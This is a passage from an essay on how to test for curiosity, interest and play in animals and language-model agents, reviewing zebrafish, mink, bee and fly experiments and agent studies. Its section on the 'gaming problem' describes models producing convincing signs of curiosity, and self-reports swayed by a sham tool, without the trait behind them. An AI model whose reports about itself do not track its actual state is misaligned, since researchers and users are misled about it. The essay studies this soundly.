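But this test assumes that curiosity and the search for reward are separate motives. *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* argues that people's curiosity is a mechanism for making their knowledge as useful as possible, and that what they are curious about depends on how their surroundings work. If this is right, a curious system might also stop exploring a world where knowledge was never useful. Stopping would then be weaker evidence against curiosity, but continuing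 to explore would still be good evidence for it.

The last test adapts the devaluation experiments with rats. The experimenter trains the machine's model on the puzzle while the machine is elsewhere, which removes the information the puzzle offered, much as spoiling the food removes its value to the rat. A machine that compares what it knows with what it could learn should skip the puzzle the next time it has a choice. Many machines with an intrinsic reward would fail, because they store only a running value for each action, such as "puzzle = 0.4". They would return to the puzzle several times, learning nothing, before that value fell.

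## What shows interest or play?

Curiosity should fade once the subject has the information, but an interested subject should keep returning even when it has nothing left to learn and gets no outside reward. A machine that keeps returning to a puzzle because of an outdated stored value could easily be mistaken for an interested one, but its visits eventually stop.

### Measuring interest

Suppose two parrots get the same toy, which takes 20 minutes to understand. The first parrot is merely curious. It plays for 12 minutes on the first day, 6 on the second and 2 on the third, then ignores the toy. The second plays for about 12 minutes every day. Both play for about the same time on the first day, so the length of a single encounter is weak evidence of interest, and return visits are better evidence.

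But curiosity can also bring an animal back. The first parrot might return after a month because it has forgotten how the toy works. An animal's response to something repeated usually weakens, which is called habituation, but it often recovers after a break. Something that keeps changing, like a window onto a busy street, could attract a curious animal every day.

Giving a parrot a choice between two familiar toys helps separate interest from curiosity, fear of unfamiliar things and the desire for food. If the parrot has nothing left to learn from either toy and neither brings food, but it consistently goes back to the same one wherever the experimenter puts it, it is probably interested in that toy. Offering a second toy also matters because an animal with only one thing to do may spend a lot of time on it without liking it much.

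### Thirty objects for zebrafish

Franks, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in zebrafish (Danio rerio)?*, studied 60 adult fish in six tanks of ten, furnished with gravel, rocks and artificial plants. Over a month, they hung 30 unfamiliar objects in each tank, one at a time, for ten minutes each. They filmed the first and last 100 seconds, and another 100 seconds at least an hour beforehand. Their measure was

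interest = fish within two body lengths of the object − fish in the same area beforehand

For the first ten objects, this averaged 0.77 fish at the start of the ten minutes (p < 0.0001) and 0.36 at the end (p < 0.01). For the last ten, it averaged 0.06 at the start and 0.16 at the end, neither significantly above zero. Each object appeared early in some tanks and late in others, so the decline wasn't caused by duller objects coming later.

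In the first ten presentations, some objects consistently attracted more fish than others, and object identity explained 11% of the variation (p < 0.01). A small white shell and a large neon pink ball were popular. People had rated how complex each object was, how unlikely a fish would be to meet it in nature and how much it resembled a predator, but none of these ratings predicted the fish's preferences. Franks and colleagues suggest that smell or the flow of water around an object may matter more to a fish.

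They take prolonged attention to particular objects as a sign that the fish were seeking information, and distinguish it from a brief attraction to anything new. Objects that drew more fish at the start also tended to draw more at the end, but this is not clear evidence that attention lasted, because both scores subtract the same earlier count of fish in that area. If that count happened to be low, both scores would be higher.

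The evidence that novelty attracted the fish late in the study is also weak. The first fish still arrived quickly, but the typical delay across the study was under a second, which suggests one of the ten fish was often already nearby.

Fear doesn't seem to explain the results. Stressed zebrafish tend to dive, but the share of fish near the bottom fell by 26 percentage points when an object appeared. However, the objects hung just below the surface, so any fish that approached one had to leave the bottom.

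The fish may also have expected food. They ate flakes twice a day, and someone handling the lid could have signalled that more were coming. This would explain why they kept leaving the bottom in the later presentations, when they no longer gathered around the object, but not why they preferred some objects to others. Lowering the rod without an object would have been a useful control, but the experiment didn't include this.

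Since each object appeared only once and alone, the experiment couldn't test whether fish would return to a favourite or choose it over another object. The results fit curiosity at least as well as interest. Franks and colleagues suggest that the fish were at first learning what to expect from the procedure, and had little left to learn after 20 objects that did nothing but hang in the tank. To test for interest, an experimenter could leave the shell and the pink ball in the tank until both were familiar, then regularly swap their positions and see whether the fish followed one of them.

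### Bored mink

An animal may also investigate things because its cage is dull. *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink* (Meagher and Mason, 2012) compared 16 mink in bare wire cages with 13 that could also use a larger cage with running water, shelves and toys. The mink had lived this way for about seven months.

Meagher and Mason expected a bored animal to pay more attention to everything, even unpleasant things. An apathetic animal should pay less attention to everything, and one that had lost its capacity for pleasure should lose interest in things it would normally enjoy. They therefore presented mink with ten very different stimuli for five minutes each. Some were probably unpleasant, such as puffs of air and a glove used to handle the mink. Others, such as a maraca and a scented candle, had no obvious meaning for a mink. They also included a moving toothbrush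 because mink like to chase it.

The mink from bare cages touched all kinds of stimuli sooner (p = 0.003). They also spent more time looking at and touching the stimuli, although when each category was considered separately, the difference was clear only for the meaningless objects. They ate more treats too (p = 0.037), but Meagher and Mason used a stricter threshold because they ran many tests, and this result didn't meet it.

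The experimenters checked for fear by counting retreats, screams and sprays of scent, and found no difference between the two groups. Hunger didn't seem to explain the difference in treats eaten either, since both groups ate about as much of their regular food. But the enriched mink had other things to do. The experimenters cancelled a test if a mink wouldn't leave its enriched cage, because mink in there tended to ignore the stimulus. Even a mink that came out may have left the candle sooner because it wanted to get back to the water. Testing both groups in the same empty cage would remove this problem. The enriched mink also got a new object every month, so unfamiliar things may have seemed less unusual to them.

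Boredom is still a reasonable explanation, especially for the attention to unpleasant things, but enrichment may not always have this effect. *Early-life enrichment in American mink (Neogale vison)* cites experiments in which enriched mink were less fearful and sometimes explored more.

So for the zebrafish, a quick approach to every new object could indicate boredom as easily as curiosity. Franks and colleagues raise this possibility, since even a well-furnished tank probably offers less variety than the wild. A preference for particular objects doesn't rule out boredom, because the mink from bare cages, like the enriched mink, were slowest to touch the unpleasant stimuli.

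Boredom and interest can also occur together. Someone bored in a waiting room may pick up a magazine about sailing and become interested in sailing. The test of her interest is whether she keeps reading about it when she has other things to do.

### Working for food that is free

Many animals will work for food even when the same food is freely available beside them, a behaviour called contrafreeloading. In 1963, the psychologist Glen Jensen described it in rats, which pressed a lever for some of their food although they could have taken all of it from a dish. At first sight, this is strong evidence that an animal values the activity for itself, because it could get the food more easily.

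The work may provide information. A rat that sometimes presses the lever finds out whether it still delivers food, which would be useful if the dish were ever empty. Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus developed an explanation of this kind in a 1997 review, which Franks and colleagues cite for the idea that information helps animals exploit resources. If this explanation is right, the rat should press less once the lever is completely predictable, and more after a change makes it uncertain again. The behaviour would then be closer to curiosity, or to seeking information for later use, than to interest.

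The rat might instead press out of habit, since experimenters usually train it on the lever before they offer free food. To test this, they could let another group of rats take food from the dish for just as long. Or the rat might like the lever's click or the way pellets arrive one at a time. If so, it should lose interest in the lever if the dish also clicked and released single pellets.

Boredom could also matter here. A rat in a bare cage has little to do except eat, and pressing a lever makes eating take longer. If the rat stopped pressing once it had tunnels and other rats for company, it probably hadn't been very interested in the lever. The best evidence of interest would be a rat that kept pressing a familiar, reliable lever in a cage full of alternatives, without extensive training and with free food delivered in the same way as the food it earned.

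### Five criteria for play

Play is a form of interest in which the subject returns to an activity, sometimes with an object, without needing an outside reward. The American ethologist Gordon Burghardt proposed five criteria for recognising it across species. Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022), in *Do bumble bees play?*, describe them roughly as follows:

1. The behaviour has no complete, immediate function, such as getting food, a mate or shelter.
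2. It is voluntary, spontaneous or rewarding in itself.
3. It differs in form from the functional behaviour it resembles.
4. The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid way.
5. It begins when the animal is relaxed and not under stress.

A kitten that pounces on a ball of wool can meet all five criteria. A caged bear that paces the same figure of eight all day fails the fourth and probably the fifth. The criteria are useful because they exclude several ordinary causes of repeated behaviour, but *Social object play between captive bottlenose and Risso's dolphins* notes that it is somewhat difficult to show that an animal meets them all. The criteria do not require the animal to compare feedback with an expectation, so an animal could play without showing the second half of the sign.

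### Bumblebees that roll balls

In an earlier experiment, researchers trained bumblebees to roll balls for a reward and noticed that the bees often rolled them for no apparent benefit. Galpayage Dona and colleagues investigated this with 45 bees. A clear path led from the nest to unlimited sugar water and pollen. Nine loose wooden balls lay on one side of the path, and nine balls were stuck to the floor on the other. The bees had access for three hours a day over 18 days.

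The bees rolled balls 910 times, with individual totals ranging from 1 to 117, and 37 of the 45 kept rolling them for at least another day after feeding in the feeding area. Before their first roll, the bees entered the area with loose balls and the area with fixed balls about equally often. Afterwards, they visited the loose balls 1,467 times and the fixed ones 952 times (p < 0.001). They therefore seem to have returned for the movement and not just for the sight of the balls.

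For the first criterion, the main alternative explanations are that the bees were looking for food, clearing clutter or trying to mate. The balls never provided food, and no bee extended its tongue towards a ball or bit one, as it might at a flower. Females' ball rolling also peaked at a younger age than their foraging. Clearing clutter is unlikely because the balls were outside the nest and away from the path. Bees also rolled them in various directions, sometimes towards the path, and often continued after reaching a wall. The males tried to mate 16 times, always with females, and never exposed their genitals while rolling a ball.

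A second experiment helps to distinguish ball rolling from curiosity. In the first, rolling increased over the bees' first few days and then declined, perhaps because the balls lost their novelty. The team therefore gave balls to 13 bees that were at most three days old and 33 that were over ten days old. The balls were new to both groups, but the young bees rolled an average of 11 balls each and the older ones 4 (p = 0.02), so age matters as well as novelty. The initial rise also fits curiosity poorly, since bees should have learned most about the balls in their first few encounters.

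The third experiment tested whether rolling is rewarding. For two days, 42 females passed alternately through a blue chamber and a yellow one on their way to food, and only one of the colours contained balls. They then chose between the two chambers, both now empty. The odds of choosing yellow were about 5.5 times as high for bees that had found balls in the yellow chamber as for those that had found them in the blue one (p = 0.026). The estimate is very imprecise, as the data are compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.2 to 24. The comparison chamber also had no objects at all, and bees might prefer a chamber with something in it, whether or not they can roll it. Putting fixed balls in the comparison chamber would have tested this.

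The results fit the third and fourth criteria fairly well. Rotating an object isn't part of how bees handle flowers, and the rolls varied from 0.4 to 31 seconds. For the fifth, the experimenters kept the bees well fed, did not handle them during testing and did not isolate them. But they concede that the bees may have rolled balls because the laboratory offered too little stimulation. As with the mink, giving some of the bees a richer environment would test this. If they still went out of their way to roll balls, boredom would be a less likely explanation.

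Harvard University describes experiments in which fruit flies did not at first seek out balls that offered no reward, but engaged with them after repeated guided exposure. The flies paid more attention as the balls became more familiar, which curiosity alone wouldn't predict.

### Flies on a carousel

Bees cause the movement of the balls they roll, so their behaviour at least resembles the first part of the sign. *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster* (Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth, 2025) describes flies that seek movement they don't produce. In the study, fruit flies had access to a small spinning disc. Some avoided it, but others visited it repeatedly and stayed for long periods.

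According to Leipzig University (2025), the experimenters put 190 flies, one at a time, under a glass dome about a centimetre high and filmed each for 3 to 14 days. The flies had no room to fly onto the carousel, and software tracked where they went. An earlier version of the study, Triphan and Huetteroth's *Seeking voluntary passive movement in flies is play-like behavior*, classed a fly as a seeker if it spent more than 5% of its time (about 72 minutes a day) on the carousel, and as an avoider if it spent no more than 0.5% there. Even the seekers spent most of their time on the food.

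The experimenters distinguished flies that walked onto the carousel from those that jumped on in an uncoordinated way, and found that regular visitors rarely arrived by accident. When two carousels spun alternately, flies followed the movement from one to the other, which is good evidence that the spinning, rather than the location, attracted them.

It's less clear that the attraction is play. A moth that flies to a lamp also seeks stimulation, and a simple robot with a rotation sensor could move to whichever carousel was spinning. The flies' repeated arrivals and departures look less like a fixed attraction, but an attraction that weakened with exposure and recovered afterwards could also produce them.

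It is also doubtful whether the flies meet two of Burghardt's criteria for play. A fly can stand on a disc without moving unusually, so it meets the third criterion only because the situation is unusual. It may not meet the fifth, because a fly kept alone under a dome for days could be stressed or bored even if it has food.

The sign doesn't predict this behaviour, because it concerns feedback from a system's own actions, and the carousel supplies exafference, sensory change from an outside cause. The tethered flies described earlier even avoided flight directions in which the experimenter added visual motion they couldn't control. But a fly on the carousel can step off, so it controls whether the disc moves it, though not how. In that sense the spinning is a consequence of the fly's own action, and the fly might well expect to spin when it steps on. The behaviour is therefore compatible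 with the sign, but the sign doesn't explain why a fly would want to be moved.

Triphan and colleagues propose, but don't claim to have shown, that riding the carousel helps to train the fly's internal model of its body. A fly on a carousel can feel itself turn without having sent a motor command, which could help it learn which part of the sensation comes from its own movement. The comparison with doing nothing that Wilkins and Stathis recommend could help in the same way. Leipzig University's *die ethologische bedeutung von freiwilliger passiver bewegung* describes a plan to compare the courtship success of males that have used a carousel with that of other males. This could show whether the experience benefits the males, but not whether better prediction is the reason.

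A more direct test would be whether flies that have used a carousel are better at correcting for an unexpected push. How often they visit could also help distinguish curiosity from interest. If the flies are seeking information about their bodies, they should visit less as their predictions improve, and more again if an experimenter changes how turning feels, for example by attaching a tiny weight to one side. If they are interested in the spinning itself, they should keep coming back even when they have nothing left to learn.

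## What do the tests show about language models?

Unlike the flies on the carousel, a large language model could learn from many examples of how interested creatures behave. It is a network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing, and then train further to follow instructions. To turn it into an agent, they put it inside a program that carries out the model's commands, such as reading a file, adds the results to the model's text and runs the model again. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) argues that a model which only responds to the text it is given isn't an agent, because an agent must also affect its environment, pursue goals over several steps and keep track of its situation. The surrounding program can help with all of these, so it makes sense to test the model and the program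 together.

### Ten cycles without a task

A language model does nothing until a program calls it. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, put six models in a loop that called each one again as soon as it finished. The models could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who generally wrote only in reply. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

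| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one project, o3 began with ant colonies, devised a search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave warning scents, and wrote a program to test it.

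Whether the agents acted spontaneously depends partly on whether the loop counts as part of the agent, since the loop determined when the model ran. The prompt is a bigger problem, because at the start of each cycle it described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose what to explore. Unlike the tethered flies, which faced a blank wall, these agents had an instruction in front of them the whole time. The prompt explains why o3 explored something, though not why it chose ants. Wilson and colleagues hold that an action performed on someone else's behalf isn't fully autonomous, and this arguably applies to exploring in response to the prompt.

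The consistency of the runs is also weaker evidence than it looks. Szeider set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, between 0 and 0.2. Near 0, a model almost always picks the likeliest word, so three similar runs may be closer to one run repeated than to three independent observations. (Grok 4 had a temperature of 0 and still produced all three patterns, so the setting can't be the whole explanation.)

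Some agents that seem to work unprompted have an obvious trigger. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session in which an agent chose its own maintenance jobs. The session began when the system sent a message saying the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent then followed built-in routines, so its work was a long and complicated reaction to that message.

### Free choice in an office

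The closest thing to a replication used plainer prompts. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models simulated office files, such as a hospital's staffing tables, from four public services. In 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns, the prompt was "Do what you want." or something similarly open. Only the agent could change the files, so no outside event could trigger an action partway through a run.

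The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs, but in 80.3% they reached the turn or time limit without writing a file. In 32.4%, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so some of this inactivity comes from the set-up.

Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both experiments. In Szeider's loop it ran experiments on itself or discussed its own nature, while in the office it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. The prompts, tools and temperatures all differed, so we can't tell which of these changed its behaviour, but the contrast is evidence against treating either pattern as the model's default.

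Kozachek and Srivastava also tested whether rewording the open prompts changed the models' behaviour. They gave two small models four paraphrases, in 320 runs. The general type of result stayed the same, with one model still writing generic files with no real content and the other rarely writing any files. But the rates changed with the wording. In one scenario, the second model wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, in none with one paraphrase and in all of them with another. Anyone using these statements to measure how much the model wanted guidance would have got a different answer depending on a trivial choice of words.

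Neither experiment made the agents give anything up for what they chose, so neither shows how strong any preference was.

### Prediction or just more text?

A language model agent works in a closed loop because it receives the results of its commands, and those commands change what it later reads. It's harder to say whether the agent compares the results with a prediction.

In one sense, a language model is always making predictions, because it works by predicting text. Suppose a coding agent edits a program and runs a test, and the model gives "passed" a probability of 0.95 and "failed" 0.05. If the test fails, the surprise is −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits. An engineer could calculate this, but the surrounding program normally adds the word "failed" to the text and calls the model again. The model may then write that the failure is unexpected and look for a bug, perhaps because something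 inside it registered a mismatch, or because people's accounts of failed tests usually continue that way. Its behaviour would be much the same under either explanation, since its next words can depend on both the edit and the result.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete task solutions where agents would come across them, for instance in a file called "solution.sh". Finding one should have surprised any agent. In one set of terminal tasks, the agents saw the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. In a set of everyday digital tasks, the help page listed a command that would return the complete solution. One model, gpt-oss-120b, saw this listing in about 98% of runs and used the command in about 0.5%.

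A second language model examined the reasoning that two of the agents wrote down and found no case where they suspected a trap. Most of the reasoning didn't mention the solution at all, which makes it less likely that they passed it over because they preferred to do the work themselves. The agents did much better when the solution was in their instructions, so they were able to use it. The written reasoning may leave out part of what a model computes, so a mismatch signal could exist without affecting the text, but any such signal had little effect on what the agents did.

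On the terminal tasks, more computation raised the share of solutions that gpt-oss-120b used after seeing them, from 18% at low reasoning effort to 46% at high. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these rates may be out of date. Agents given a special tool for editing files completed more programming tasks but were less likely to use a solution they had seen, perhaps because the tool led them to follow a fixed routine.

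*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports behaviour in language agents that resembles habit in overtrained rats. As the agents learned to copy example runs, they more often continued with actions that didn't suit the new task after researchers replaced the original one. They could also keep acting without a usable task description, even when they acknowledged that requirements were missing. An agent can therefore take sensible-looking steps by continuing a familiar sequence rather than by pursuing a goal.

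In one of Szeider's runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly compared a prediction with what happened. It had predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its notes instead. It recorded that the prediction had failed and explained that it had felt a pull to consult its "core identity" first. The comparison required only checking one sentence against a later event, and the explanation came afterwards. In the o3 project with the ants, the model made no such comparison. It predicted that its new algorithm would fail less often than the old one, but it had no means of running the program to test this.

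### Exploring for a task and exploring to know

The planted solutions were useful, so an agent pursuing only its task had reason to open them. Engländer and colleagues say the agents lacked "environmental curiosity", but their experiment tests whether agents notice and use relevant information, which an agent could do without being curious about anything.

Much other work also measures how useful exploration is. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents had up to 100 steps to explore simulated environments before they received a task. The researchers counted how many important places, objects and states each agent found, then checked whether exploring improved its later performance. Open-source models explored little, and poor exploration sometimes made them do worse. Since the researchers told the agents to explore, even thorough exploration would mainly have shown that they follow instructions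 well.

The office experiment is more relevant to curiosity because some of its agents had no task. These agents read the records in 96.9% of runs, compared with 50.0% for agents asked to summarise the files, even though their reading had no obvious use. But across the whole experiment, including the runs with a task, agents spent 27.3% of turns re-reading files and only 7.9% reading a record for the first time. A curious agent should move on from an unchanged file once it knows the contents. If anything, the repetition resembles the pacing of a caged bear, as when one model spent 36 of 50 turns listing folders.

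In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current language-model agents explore randomly rather than out of curiosity. They say a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions, choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and keep what it has learned after the text of the current session is gone. If no subject is set, the agent must also choose what to investigate. Their main objection is that a model's parameters stay fixed while it works, and only the text it receives changes.

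One could reply that a model can learn from this text. If an agent presses three unfamiliar buttons and then correctly predicts what the fourth will do, it has learned something, whichever part of the system stores it. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that such learning may meet their first two requirements, but argue that it doesn't make the agent choose actions in order to learn, and that it disappears with the text. The first point is stronger, because lasting memory seems a strange requirement for curiosity. Someone with severe amnesia can be desperate to know what is in a parcel, even though she will have forgotten by the evening.

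Amayuelas and colleagues also suggest a good behavioural test. When two actions are equally useful for the task, a curious agent should prefer the one it will learn more from, and should lose this preference when researchers remove its internal reward for learning. The second part of the test can't be applied to an ordinary language model, which has no separate reward to remove. For such systems, Amayuelas and colleagues say the right conclusion is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which leaves open whether the systems have it.

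Some systems do have such a reward. Amayuelas and colleagues describe AutoDiscovery, which measures a language model's belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data. A search program gets more reward when the belief changes more, and uses that reward to decide what to test next. The system therefore seeks information for its own sake in much the same way as the simpler machines with intrinsic rewards. But the search program does the seeking, and the language model could be indifferent to the information.

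An agent can also set a goal just by writing it down. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that reads a user's prompts and feedback but sets its own tasks. An agent might write "I want to understand ant colonies", but this goal may have little effect unless something then checks whether the agent's understanding has improved.

### Conversations that drift to the same place

Some models keep returning to one subject, as an interested system would. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that when two copies of Claude 4 talked to each other with minimal instructions, they tended to end in what it called a "spiritual bliss attractor". According to *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached this kind of spiritual or symbolic talk in the first half of a conversation and stayed there.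 Other conversations never did. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the classifying.)

Models can also drift in other directions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that the average score for neutral emotion rose from 0.66 to 0.79 over conversations with Grok 4.1 and fell from 0.57 to 0.46 over conversations with Claude Haiku.

This may be interest, but feedback alone could explain it. Each message becomes part of the input for the next, so a small bias can build up. If every message were 10% more effusive than the one before, the twentieth would be about six times as effusive as the first. The flies with reversed visual feedback went into a runaway spin for a similar reason, and people don't take their spinning as a sign of interest.

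Researchers could adapt the test with two familiar toys to distinguish between these explanations. They could start many new conversations, offer the model a choice between two subjects it has already discussed at length, and vary the order and wording of the options. A model with an interest should keep choosing the same subject, even without earlier messages steering it towards that choice.

### The gaming problem

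Even a consistent choice would be hard to interpret, because human writing is full of scientists puzzling over odd results, children asking why and enthusiasts talking at length about their hobbies. A model that predicts such writing well will produce convincing signs of curiosity and interest whether or not it has either. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem, and Birch gives it a chapter in his book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). A model can pass the test without trying to fool anyone, because it learned from the writing of people whose behaviour the test is based on.

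*Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) raised the same doubt about Google's language model LaMDA, which one of the company's engineers had declared sentient. LaMDA said it was aware of its existence, but it could have learned that idea of sentience from its training text.

Because language models can imitate curious people, passing a test can be almost no evidence of curiosity. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of curious models and 90% of models without curiosity would write that a strange result fascinates them. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06. A failure can still be informative. People who came across a file labelled as the solution would usually at least remark on it, so the agents that ignored it weren't imitating curious people very well.

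Models' reports about themselves are especially easy to influence. *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026) describes an experiment in which four models submitted data to a checker that rejected every attempt for a new reason. At each step, they rated how unpleasant the task was from 1 to 7. Some could use a tool that supposedly cleared their "internal buffers" but did nothing. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used it (p < 0.001), whereas a neutral status check made little difference. The models may have just written whatever fitted the text, or the tool's message may have changed some internal state, like a placebo. Szeider points out that in either case the ratings didn't track the task, which was still impossible. A model's claim to find a subject fascinating may be just as unreliable.

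### Ways around the problem

One remedy is to check what a model says against its internal activity. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) did this for claims about sentience by training classifiers on that activity. In one test, Qwen3-32B's answers gave an average probability of 0.12 that it was sentient and 0.97 that people were. The classifier's figures were 0.07 and 0.98, so it found no sign that the model was hiding a belief in its own sentience.

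To test for curiosity, researchers could look for an internal signal that grows when a tool's result is surprising, then suppress that signal and see whether the agent investigates less. The zebrafish experiments used a similar method to establish the role of the glia. But a model that writes good fiction must also represent its characters' surprise, so researchers would need to show that the signal responds to what the agent itself failed to predict and affects what the agent does next.

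Another remedy is to remove descriptions of curiosity from the training text. If the model still investigated things for no reward, it couldn't have copied the behaviour from those descriptions. But deleting the word "curious" would achieve very little, because every question on an internet forum is an example of someone wanting to know something. Deleting all the examples would leave very little text, and a model trained on it might fail the test because it was bad at everything.

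It may be easier to change the test so that imitation gives the wrong answer. An agent could choose between a "mysterious glowing orb" that behaves randomly and a "grey dial" that follows a rule it hasn't yet worked out. An agent imitating stories about curious people would presumably choose the orb, while one that wanted to learn should soon prefer the dial. The result wouldn't be conclusive, since real people can also be slow to leave something random.

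The third possibility is to make the agent give something up for information, as experimenters did with macaques. What it gives up has to matter to it. If a prompt says that looking in a box loses ten points, the points are just more text, and a model can imitate someone who happily gives them up. A limit on the number of steps would be better for an agent trained to finish tasks. If it has 50 steps, needs about 45 and uses ten to investigate something irrelevant, it will probably fail. But a poorly trained agent might waste ten steps too, so, as with simpler machines, the agent would also have to stop investigating once it had nothing left to learn.

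### Function or imitation?

On one reading, how the system works now matters, not the fact that its behaviour came from human text. Similarly, the origin of a machine's reward doesn't settle whether the machine is curious. A coding agent that runs a test, sees it fail and repairs the program is adjusting its actions to their results, which is agency on a lenient account. Szeider's table gives some support to the idea that models also have lasting tendencies without a task.

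On the other reading, the model continues a prompt about freedom and exploration as it would continue the first page of a certain kind of story. In his 2025 paper, Szeider considers training on human text the most plausible explanation for his agents' behaviour. In the later lecture, he adds that this is only one competing explanation and doesn't rule out something else.

A language model can imitate curious people and also be curious, just as a program that imitates chess players well enough is playing chess. A model would be curious in the functional sense if it had learned from people to choose what to inspect by how much it could find out, to give something up for that information, and to stop when it knew the answer. Experiments so far haven't shown this. The models tested talk fluently about exploration but often explore badly, which fits imitation of people's words better than imitation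 of their skill.

The curiosity may also belong to a character the model is playing rather than to the model itself. A novelist can write a curious detective without caring who committed the murder, and a model might produce a curious explorer with one prompt and a bored clerk with another. Researchers could tell an agent to play the clerk, then see whether it still picked the more informative of two equally useful actions. If it still did, the preference would be hard to explain as part of the act. Losing the preference wouldn't prove much, because a curious person could also play the clerk convincingly.

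## Does passing the tests say anything about feeling?

A language model could be curious in the functional sense and still feel nothing while it investigated. Philosophers call feeling "phenomenal consciousness", meaning that there is something it is like to be in a given state. This is true of having a toothache but presumably not of releasing a hormone. The experiments on flies, fish and monkeys don't measure whether the animals feel anything. Some theorists nevertheless think that feeling comes from the mechanism behind the second half of the sign, which uses a copy of the motor command to tell which sensory changes the animal caused.

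### A touch on the finger

*The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (Vallortigara, 2021) starts from the same problem as the hoverfly experiments, but with touch. When a worm crawls, the ground stimulates touch receptors in its skin, yet the worm doesn't pull back as it would if something else touched it in a similar way.

He connects this with a distinction made by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. Someone who smells a rose has an agreeable feeling, which Reid called sensation, and also detects that a rose is there, which he called perception. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey describes the two as "what is happening to me" and "what is happening out there". People with blindsight, which follows damage to the visual part of the brain, seem to have perception alone. They can identify things in front of them if someone persuades them to guess, but have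 no feeling of seeing them.

The usual account of corollary discharge explains why the worm ignores its own touches, but not why a person sitting still feels a touch. To explain this, Vallortigara adopts Humphrey's idea that a sensation is something the body does. In early animals, a stimulus set off a small reaction at the place it touched. Because that reaction was a movement, the nervous system could copy its command, as it does for a step or a turn. Vallortigara's comparator therefore takes two motor signals instead of the usual motor signal and sensory signal.

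| Event | Copy of the local reaction | Copy of the arm's command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finger moves and meets a small pyramid | Present | Present, and cancels the first copy | Perception of an object without sensation |
| The pyramid moves and hits the resting finger | Present | Absent | Sensation on the finger |

On this account, an uncancelled copy gives the touch a sense of authorship, which is what we call feeling it. Vallortigara applies the idea to vision too, noting that we see nothing while our eyes jump from one point to another. He concludes that animals with a corollary discharge should be conscious, although their sensations may be nothing like ours. He expects animals that stay fixed in one place to have no sensation.

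If he is right, an animal feels least when its prediction succeeds. When a tethered fly turns and the scene moves as expected, the fly should have no sensation of that motion. The sign would show only that the fly has machinery it might use for feeling at other times. Even that is uncertain, because the recordings from flies and crickets found copies of commands to turn or sing, but the theory requires a copy of the body's small reaction to the stimulus itself.

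The finger example is also less clear than it looks. Reid thought that we have sensations all the time but rarely attend to them, which fits what happens when someone reaches out and touches a pyramid. The feeling on the fingertip is faint, but most people can notice it if they try, whereas Vallortigara's model implies that there is no feeling to notice. Someone who deliberately presses a finger onto a drawing pin also feels it, despite knowing exactly what is coming.

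Even if the comparator works as Vallortigara describes, it would explain how a nervous system could label some touches as its own responses, but not why a touch with that label should feel like anything. He raises the same objection to earlier theories of reafference, and it's hard to see how a second motor signal answers it.

He considers people who can feel without moving, such as patients with locked-in syndrome, who are awake but almost completely paralysed. He answers that evolution gradually moved the local reaction inwards, first to the sensory nerves and then into the brain, so the brain can now issue and copy the command without any movement. This accounts for these patients but makes the theory harder to test, because an observer can no longer look for the reaction on the body's surface.

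### A self that need not feel

Vallortigara draws on work by Jékely and colleagues, who make a more modest claim. They say that reafferent sensing contributes to a "body-self", a form of organisation that lets a many-celled animal sense and act as a single unit. The body-self includes the animal's sensors, its muscles or cilia, and its body shape, and it separates the animal from its surroundings. They distinguish it from notions of self that involve conscious experience.

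An animal can have more or less of a body-self. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, has several separate nerve networks, each responsible for particular behaviours. They affect one another mainly because they pull on the same soft body. A swimming jellyfish has to coordinate its body more tightly. In animals with a corollary discharge, the nervous system also distinguishes what the animal did from what happened to it. Jékely and colleagues call this a self in a richer sense.

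The larva of the marine worm *Platynereis* shows how far Jékely and colleagues' view is from Vallortigara's. It swims by beating its cilia, which drives water past its body. Some of its flow sensors sit at the very front, where this current is close to zero, so they can respond to outside disturbances without the larva copying any motor command. Jékely and colleagues count the placement of the sensors as part of what makes the larva a unit. If Vallortigara is right, that placement should contribute nothing to feeling, although an observer who saw the larva ignore its own current and react to another animal's might well infer that it has a comparator.

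### Corrections that people don't notice

People can report what they feel, so both claims can be checked against their reports. Butz and colleagues point out that perception and action also operate without awareness. For instance, the brain compensates for eye movements several times a second, and hardly anyone notices. This is consistent with Vallortigara's view, since he expects no sensation when one signal cancels the other.

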